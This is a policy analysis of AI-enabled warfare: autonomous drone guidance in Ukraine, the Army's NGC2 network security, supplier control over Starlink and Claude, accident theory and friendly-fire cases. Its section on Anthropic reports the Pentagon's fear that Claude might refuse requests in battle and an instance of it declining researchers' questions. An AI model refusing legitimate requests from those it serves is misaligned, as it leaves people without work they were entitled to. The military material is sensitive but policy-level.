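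Terminal guidance spread quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Ukraine had dozens of terminal guidance systems, some installed in thousands of drones. Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

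CSIS puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with it. The gain is probably smaller for experienced crews. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 put the rate at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. If those figures are right, the software roughly doubles the rate for an average unit and helps beginners most. The CSIS study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial, and its sources count landing within a "reasonable radius" as good enough.

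Target lock leaves the choice of target to the pilot but may remove the chance to change it. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 300 metres hits 12 seconds later. The study gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone that locked on from those distances would take 40 or 80 seconds to hit, easily enough time for a civilian car to pull up beside a targeted truck.

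In a newer use of the Hornet, people may not choose the individual target. Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence company Janes says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. Under the US definitions, that would be an autonomous weapon, because "military vehicles in this area" is a class of target and not a specific group. But El HuffPost reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people still play a significant part in every system now in use, especially in choosing targets. Ukraine's official position is also that a human must make any decision to strike. Brown may be describing something the Hornet can do but crews rarely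 use, or Ukraine may count the choice of area as the human decision.

Russia may also be moving toward autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She does not establish that the drones used that day chose their own targets.

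### Whether jamming makes autonomy unavoidable

Duck of Minerva, an international-relations blog, published an early argument that networked forces would end up with weapons that act alone. Because a network separates sensors from weapons, both depend on links, which an enemy will attack. A weapon that has to wait for approval is useless when the links are cut, so its owner has a reason to put the sensor and the authority to fire on the same platform.

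Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports much of this argument, since jamming clearly drove both sides to put navigation and terminal guidance on board. The evidence for the last step, letting software choose the target, is weaker. A force can also respond to jamming in ways that keep a person involved.

**Better links** help more with stopping an attack than with supervising one. A stop order might need only 100 bits, compared with 4 million for a second of video. If a radio takes a full second to send those 100 bits, at the same power and across the same range of frequencies, each bit carries 40,000 times as much energy as a bit of video. In an ideal case, a jammer would need 40,000 times the power to block the order, or would need to be 200 times closer. Real radios gain less, and an operator without video may not know a stop order is needed. A second route also helps, provided it doesn't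 pass through the same satellites. After the July outage, Brovdi called for more varied links and Dmitriev for local ones that work without the internet.

**Fibre-optic cable** keeps the pilot in control until impact. The drone unreels a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is good evidence that jamming does not always push a force towards autonomy, although it covers only one branch of Ukraine's forces. Cables can snag or break, and the spool limits the drone's range. Cable suits a drone attacking a trench a few kilometres away, but not a Hornet flying 100 miles or a fleet of boats crossing the Pacific.

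**Limits approved in advance** are the usual answer for longer distances. War on the Rocks published an argument that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that people remain accountable because they authorise force before deployment. The claim about accountability is convincing for a missile that spends ten minutes looking for a warship in a small patch of open sea. It is much weaker for a drone that searches roads for hours, because the person who authorised the flight knew little about what the drone would find there.

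**Refusing to attack without contact** gives people the most control over the attack but loses the most opportunities. If jamming cuts the link in four attacks out of five, a force that follows this rule gives up four-fifths of its attacks or has to send five times as many drones to complete the same number. A force could instead let a drone finish an attack if the link fails in the last ten seconds before impact, when the pilot has just seen the target, and require it to break off if the link fails earlier. The threshold would have to vary by place, since ten seconds is long enough for someone to walk out of a house.

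## Who can see, change or switch off the network

Even when every link works, a commander's control depends on the people who administer the network. They create accounts, install software and can shut down applications. They also determine who can relabel a track and which version of the identification program is running, although they do not approve attacks. In the case of the truck under the trees, an administrator could give a clerk the same approval button that the officer has.

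### What administrators control

| Administrative power | Use in the truck case | What a commander loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Set who may view the track and who may change its label | Assurance that only trained staff can turn a truck into a launcher |
| Activity logs | Record which account changed the label, and when | The means to find out what else that account changed |
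| Software updates | Install, delay or reverse a new version | Confidence that the system behaves as it did in training |
| Model replacement | Swap the model that labels images | Knowledge of which mistakes to expect |
| Common data layer | Run the data store that every application uses | A way to correct a wrong record everywhere at once |

Access rights are hard to set person by person. A division of 12,000 soldiers with 40 applications would need 480,000 decisions. Administrators therefore usually define roles, such as imagery analyst, and give each role a set of rights. With 60 roles they face only 2,400 decisions, but one careless decision affects everyone in the role.

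Logs are useful during a battle as well as in a later inquiry. If staff discover that somebody relabelled a bus as a launcher, they can use the log to find the account responsible and check everything else it was used to change that day. Without a log, they wouldn't know which other labels to distrust. The people whose actions are logged must not be able to alter or delete the log, because otherwise an intruder with an administrator's account could erase the evidence.

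A quick software update can fix a weakness before an enemy finds it, but it can also change how the software behaves on the night before an attack. If a division runs 40 applications and each gets a new version every two weeks, it installs about three updates a day. A commander can ask for a freeze on updates before an operation and accept the known weaknesses while it lasts. Being able to return to the previous version makes a quick update less risky.

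A replacement machine-learning model can make new errors even if its overall score is higher. Suppose the old model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one labels 920 correctly. The new model may have corrected 70 old errors and introduced 50 new ones. Operators who had learned to double-check the old model's labels for trucks under tarpaulins would have no experience with the new errors. They need to see which labels changed as well as the two scores.

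The common data layer is the software through which many applications read and write the same military data. Engineers need 40 connections to link 40 applications through the layer, but might need up to 780 to link them in pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Corrections and mistakes both then reach every application, and whoever runs the layer can affect all 40 at once.

### The Army's new command system

The US Army is building such a layer into Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for tasks such as artillery, supply and airspace. The first contract, worth $99.6 million over 11 months, went to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

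On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* reports that, according to Chiulli, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and no log tracked what they did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that the Army still had to assess.

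These faults made one another worse. An intruder who took over one ordinary account could have read almost anything, and no log would have exposed the misuse. Chiulli warned that an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without being detected, although nothing published indicates that one did.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of the process of sorting and reducing weaknesses. He said staff had fixed many of them within days or weeks and he thought only one application still had some, according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025).

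Palantir's answer may be true, but it would not settle the matter, because access rights and logs depend on how all the parts of the platform work together. Garciga's comment about the last application concerns flaws in code and does not show that the Army could now see what users were doing. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated "several" risks, a more limited claim than Anduril's.

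Gaps are normal in a new prototype, and a security review is meant to find them, but soldiers were already using this one to fire real weapons. On 30 September, Anduril published an article about an exercise in which soldiers had used it for 26 live howitzer missions.

### From prototype to "ready to scale"

The Army tested NGC2 with the 4th Infantry Division over the following months. An exercise in May 2026 included cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). On 22 June the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, using its own Lattice software, Palantir's Foundry and data tools from a company called Raft. The order falls under a ten-year agreement with a ceiling of $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. The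 Army did not say how much the data layer would cost.

In July, the division used NGC2 in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, California. By then the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, said every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had also been assessing the platform's defences for a year. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

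That is progress for a platform that had no record of its users' actions ten months earlier, although monitoring applications is different from recording what users do. Automatic quarantine also takes a tool away from soldiers who may be using it, so a commander needs to know who can restore it and how to work without it until then. Some soldiers at Fort Irwin had to work without parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

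Army leaders announced on 29 July that NGC2 was ready to scale. They plan to give it to I Corps headquarters next. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, was more cautious, calling it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions within five years, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators in May that he wanted it done in two or three.

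No published independent test has confirmed the fixes. Army Cyber Command's assessments are somewhat credible because the command is separate from the office buying NGC2, but it belongs to the same service and only its general statement is public. The July exercise mainly tested whether a division could fight with the platform, and a division can win a mock battle even while an intruder is secretly reading its network.

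An independent team could log in with ordinary accounts and attempt 300 actions those accounts should not allow. If the platform blocked and recorded all 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (about 3 ÷ 300, at 95 per cent confidence). The team would also need freedom to look for weaknesses, because real intruders don't choose their attempts at random. It would have to repeat the tests regularly, since the Army now plans to deliver new software continuously.

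### When a supplier can cut the service

Private companies employ some of the people who can change or switch off a network. A company that runs a live service can cut it off at any moment because every message passes through its equipment, but a company that delivers a copy of its software to a military computer may be unable to reach that copy again.

SpaceX runs Starlink as a live service and has restricted it in Ukraine several times. In September 2022, Ukraine asked the company to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that uncrewed boats could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched coverage off during the attack, then corrected himself, saying that coverage had not been on in Crimea.

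Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told staff in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. It cited three people familiar with the order. Terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said that troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly acknowledged another restriction, saying that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

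SpaceX has used the same power to help Ukraine. In early 2026 it worked with the Ukrainian defence ministry to block unregistered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using the service. A Ukrainian commander can plan around a published rule about drones or registration, but an order to cut coverage during an advance leaves no time to find another link.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

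Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, supplied the US military with copies of its software. By April 2026, Claude let Maven's users ask the system questions in ordinary language, according to Newsmax. Anthropic's contract terms barred use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which press reports describe as fully automated strikes.

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Changing Claude's behaviour requires installing a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

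In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

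On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon formally imposed it in March under two laws, and the courts have since split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the law on sabotage by an "adversary", ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

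On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that it does not require malice. The dissenting judge thought malice was required, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

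By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed copies. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training Claude, reasoning that training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused a request in battle, and pointed to an agency where Claude had declined researchers' questions, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

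The Pentagon's general worry is reasonable, because training can make a model refuse requests without any commander having chosen that. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so excluding one company does little to solve the problem. The military would have to test every supplier's models on the requests that military staff expect to make in battle.

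The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favor of the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by early December.

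Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the California record, and are hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven.

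### Whether a company should set limits

One argument for supplier limits is that the maker knows its product. Anthropic had studied how its models fail, and Amodei presented the restrictions as based on that knowledge rather than on doubts about the military's expertise. Limits can also guard against misuse that the law does not yet forbid. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Suppliers of other dangerous goods, too, are free to refuse sales for purposes they consider unsafe.

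But nobody elected the company, and its executives don't answer for a lost battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the operational uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael gave the most worrying example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A ship's crew with only 20 seconds to spare would not have time to do this.

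Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Even if Michael's account is right, the call would have applied only to the two prohibited uses. A commander could plan around a fixed ban more easily than one with exceptions granted by telephone, even though the exceptions would allow more uses.

Supplier limits are also a weak check on misuse if the military can easily switch suppliers. After leaving Maven, Google adopted principles against working on weapons, but it has since removed those restrictions. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon named Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements for Claude. If switching is difficult, a supplier's limit has more force, but it also becomes dangerous to operations. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the limit into law, which would bind the military and every supplier.

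### Dependence on one supplier

The deadlines for removing Claude give some idea of how long a switch takes. After calling Claude a security risk, the Pentagon ordered its units on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities. Meanwhile, the military used Claude in the war with Iran.

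A common data layer would probably be harder to replace than a single application, since every application depends on it. If a team needed three weeks to adapt and retest each of 40 applications, the work would take 120 team-weeks. Ten teams could finish in 12 weeks if nothing went wrong, but units would still need a working picture of the situation throughout.

Until June 2026 the Army had an alternative data layer, which Lockheed Martin was developing with the 25th Infantry Division. The Army is now merging the two designs under Anduril's lead. A single layer makes it easier for divisions to exchange data, but a serious fault could affect all 11 of them, and the Army has less leverage in a dispute with the supplier. Lockheed still leads the wider NGC2 system at the 25th, so the Army has kept some competition.

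The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees the technologies they sell. A military that relies on its supplier's engineers to explain a fault may not be able to tell whether the explanation is correct.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the government to own what they call the orchestration layer, the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and coordinates attacks across many platforms. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their argument. They believe that autonomy lies more in this software than in the individual drone, and that US rules leave it out by defining autonomous weapons according to what the munition does. They also want the layer to work with any vendor's products and to include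 its own means of evaluating AI.

Public ownership could make the software easier to inspect and let the government hire another company to maintain it. But if its staff can't read the code, the government still depends on whoever wrote it. Public ownership also would not protect against misuse by the government itself. Also, the Army credits commercial technology for getting NGC2 from prototype to division in less than a year, whereas the Pentagon's earlier attempts to network its forces mostly failed.

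The Army could get much of the benefit without writing the software. It would need to own the data and the published formats in which applications exchange it, hold the highest-level administrator accounts, and keep a tested copy of the software's last working version. Contracts would have to require the supplier to help a successor take over. The Army could check whether this works by having a second company run one brigade's data layer during an exercise and timing how long the brigade goes without a usable picture.

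## How linked systems produce results nobody ordered

An army that owns its data layer and can replace its supplier may still not know how the layer will behave when connected to other systems. Some accidents begin when each part is working roughly as designed. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

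### Accident theory and its critics

Perrow looked for two properties in a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means one event leads quickly to the next, with little spare time or equipment to interrupt the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix a mistake in one department. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought serious accidents there were bound to happen eventually. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure.

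He also saw a dilemma in running such a system. Because it is complex, people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but because it is tightly coupled, they also need to obey central orders at once. Air defence commanders face the same dilemma when they decide how much authority to delegate.

A battle network is complex because almost any sensor may feed any weapon, and tightly coupled because the target may move or a missile may arrive within minutes.

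Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. On a carrier, they found constant training, several people watching each landing, and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. During busy periods, authority moved to whoever knew most, then returned to the normal ranks afterwards. If that is right, an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority in this way.

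The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its studies cannot prove that these habits made them safe. Carrier crews also land the same types of aircraft on the same deck thousands of times. In a network that connects different units each day, people have much less chance to learn how those units behave together. The USS Gettysburg, for instance, had trained little with its carrier group before it shot down one of the group's jets.

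The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. In one incident in November 1979, test data got into the live warning system and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The redundancy that the Berkeley group valued worked, but it depended on several minutes to check and a separate source of data, and a fast network may remove both.

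### Why testing each part is not enough

A group of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The last column of the table assumes that each system runs either its current software or the previous version, which gives four combinations for every pair.

| Systems | Pairs | Groups of three | Pairs, counting two versions of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 180 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 3,120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 19,800 |

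Testing every pair among 100 systems, at one pair a day, would take more than 13 years, and the software would change long before the tests were finished. A division that runs 40 applications and installs three updates a day would have to repeat 117 pair tests daily, because it must retest each updated application with the other 39.

Testers can cover all 45 pairs in a single exercise by running all ten systems together, instead of testing one pair at a time. If each system has two versions, there are 1,024 possible set-ups, but six well-chosen ones include every combination of versions for every pair. For 100 such systems, ten set-ups are enough. Research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supports this approach. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that most failures in the software they examined depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six.

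So the number of pairs alone does not make testing hopeless. The greater difficulty is that two systems may run side by side for a week without exchanging the message that causes trouble. A fault may appear only when a link drops during a handover while the network is busy, and testers can include that situation only if they think of it. Unlike the software in the NIST study, military systems may also face an enemy searching for combinations that testers missed.

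### One fault in many units

Units that share software can all fail at the same moment for the same reason. In February 2007, a group of US F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost navigation and some communications as they crossed the International Date Line. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that they had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Sending more F-22s would not have helped, because the backups had the same fault.

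A bad update can spread faster than people can recall it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running Windows and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike found that one part of its software expected 21 inputs while another supplied 20. Earlier tests did not catch the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input.

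Updating only some of the machines in a network can cause failures. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The signal that activated the new code also revived a disused function on the eighth server, which began sending unwanted orders. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven, and they began sending unwanted orders too. Each version of the code worked with the signals its programmers had planned for, but the old version was receiving signals meant for the new one. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

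A fault in a shared machine-learning model can be harder to diagnose because nothing crashes. If every drone in a force uses one model, and that model mistakes a certain water tanker for a missile launcher, all of them will make the same mistake. Drones with different models can also make the same mistake if they all look up the vehicle in one database that is wrong.

Buying software from several makers reduces this risk by less than it seems to. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would by chance, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Models trained on similar pictures of trucks may well make the same mistakes too.

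### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, US F-15s shot down two Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose controllers direct other aircraft, was supervising the no-fly zone at the time.

The leader of the two F-15s reported a radar contact, and the controller talking to the fighters replied that he saw nothing there. When the leader reported it again, the controller confirmed radar returns at that position but did not warn that they might be friendly. The F-15s queried the helicopters by IFF, got no steady friendly reply, and flew past for a closer look. The leader identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq flew. They were Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds from above. The wingman radioed that he had seen two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds,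 although the wingman had confirmed only their number. Each pilot fired one missile about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

The official inquiry, led by Major General James Andrus, traced the accident to a chain of events that began when the task force's headquarters gave unclear guidance to the units under it. It found that nobody had properly integrated the Army's helicopter flights with other air operations. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, used the same evidence to ask why this had seemed normal to the people involved.

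| Safeguard | The plan | Local practice | Effect that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of entry | Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters often went in earlier | The pilots believed no friendly aircraft were there yet |
| IFF code | Aircraft change codes inside the zone | Army crews kept the outside code | One of the two IFF checks failed |
| Radio | Aircraft in the zone use its frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for the journey | The two groups could not hear each other |
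| Flight schedule | Pilots know which friendly flights to expect | It gave few details of helicopter flights | The pilots did not know when or where to expect them |
| AWACS | Controllers watch all aircraft | They gave helicopters little attention | Nobody warned the fighters |

Snook calls this process practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, and for three years little went wrong because helicopters and fighters seldom depended on each other. When they met, each depended on the other, and the fighter pilots acted as though everyone else still followed the original plan.

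Most of the five failures followed from the Army and the Air Force planning their flights separately, so the failures were not independent. A staff that judged the zone's safety by counting safeguards would have thought it far safer than it was.

The theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Local practice drifts in nearly every large organisation, usually harmlessly and sometimes for good reasons, so finding drift does not show that a disaster is coming. Even on Snook's account, two pilots made a simpler error when they flew close to the helicopters and still misidentified them. The inquiry also could not establish why the encrypted IFF check, which did not depend on the code for the zone, had failed.

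A modern network could have shown both services the same tracks, provided the helicopters carried working terminals and someone had kept the codes up to date. But drift also affects networks. One unit may start turning off a slow feed, or using a free-text field for something its designers never intended. To catch this, an exercise has to bring units together, let them work as they normally do, and compare their habits. Asking each unit separately whether it follows the manual would have revealed little in 1994, because the Army crews did not know that a separate code for the zone existed.

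### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

If press accounts are right, the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 were also shot down by a friendly fighter. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* said it may have been the first such air-to-air shootdown since 1994.

CENTCOM attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences but did not say whether that meant ground-based missiles or patrolling fighters. It confirmed that Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time, and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

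The Wall Street Journal's more specific account cited three people familiar with initial reports, who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and a US official who said that one pilot had launched three missiles. Another official told the Journal that the incident happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the Journal's report, as the Greek site Zougla's *Wall Street Journal* notes. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous about drones, because one had evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba the day before and killed six American soldiers, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026).

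Some physical evidence supports the same conclusion. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested the jets were shot from behind with small heat-seeking missiles. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* draws the same inference and adds that such missiles might have given the crews no warning. Being on a Kuwaiti fighter's radar would not have alarmed the crews, since those fighters were there to hunt drones. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) reports that an unconfirmed video seems to show the F/A-18 attacking at least one jet from close enough to see it.

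This evidence makes a fighter more likely than a ground battery, but it does not establish that one pilot shot down all three aircraft. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) nevertheless stated in May that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. The Congressional Research Service's updated tally of 5 October, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists only "friendly fire over Kuwait" and does not identify a shooter or a cause. Neither government has published findings on how the misidentification happened or what data the two forces were sharing.

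*A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an early New Lines Magazine commentary that leaned towards a Patriot battery as the cause, asked whether all three jets could have failed to answer IFF. If each transponder had a 5 per cent chance of failing, three independent failures would happen once in 8,000 such flights. A common cause is much more likely. The Kuwaiti side may have had the wrong codes, all three jets may have had their transponders off, or the attacking pilot may never have sent a query. The pilot may also have misidentified the group once and applied that mistake to all three jets.

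In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird blames allies for fighting one battle from several unconnected air pictures. That could be right, and Kuwait's statement that it took "joint technical measures" afterwards suggests that something technical needed attention. But Laird describes operators misreading a cluttered radar picture, which fits poorly with a pilot firing at close range. If the video is genuine, a better shared picture would have helped only if it had reached the cockpit and the pilot had looked at it.

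US Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). Rescuers recovered the pilot.

### Could opposing machines escalate a clash?

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were pricing a biology textbook by formula. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, possibly because it had no copy and would have to buy one to resell. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round until it reached $23.7 million, as the biologist Michael Eisen worked out at the time.

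Automated forces could in principle behave the same way. Suppose side A's software fires an average of 1.5 shots for each shot it receives, and side B's fires 0.8. Each full round multiplies the firing by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, so the exchange grows even though B fires fewer shots than it receives. If B fired 0.6 instead, the product would be 0.9 and the firing would die down. Neither side can do this calculation beforehand, because each keeps its own number secret.

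Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, describes the risk of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), a term he takes from the flash crash on the US stock market. In his account, rivals automate to react faster than each other, but they cannot test their systems together, so they discover how the systems interact only in a crisis. By the time leaders understand what is happening, there may be losses they feel bound to answer, and they may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

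In that crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. According to the SEC and the futures regulator, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program was set to make up 9 per cent of trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise.

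The comparison makes fast military escalation look too likely in one respect. Trading programs respond to one another in thousandths of a second, but missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them. In the example above, with a product of 1.2, the firing takes 13 rounds to grow tenfold. If each shot takes a minute to arrive and each side replies at once, those rounds last 26 minutes, long enough for a leader to order a halt if the order gets through. If the two sides are exchanging jamming or cyberattacks with a one-second delay, the rounds last 26 seconds. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for electronic and cyber operations, and for drones already close to one another.

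In other respects war would be worse than the market, because no common operator could pause both sides and a sinking can't be reversed. The futures exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, and other exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Wargames provide some evidence, but they are poor at measuring speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States and its allies faced China. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some chose more autonomous settings to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game, and its designers had to decide in advance how the machines would respond, so it shows a possible route to escalation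 but not how likely it is.

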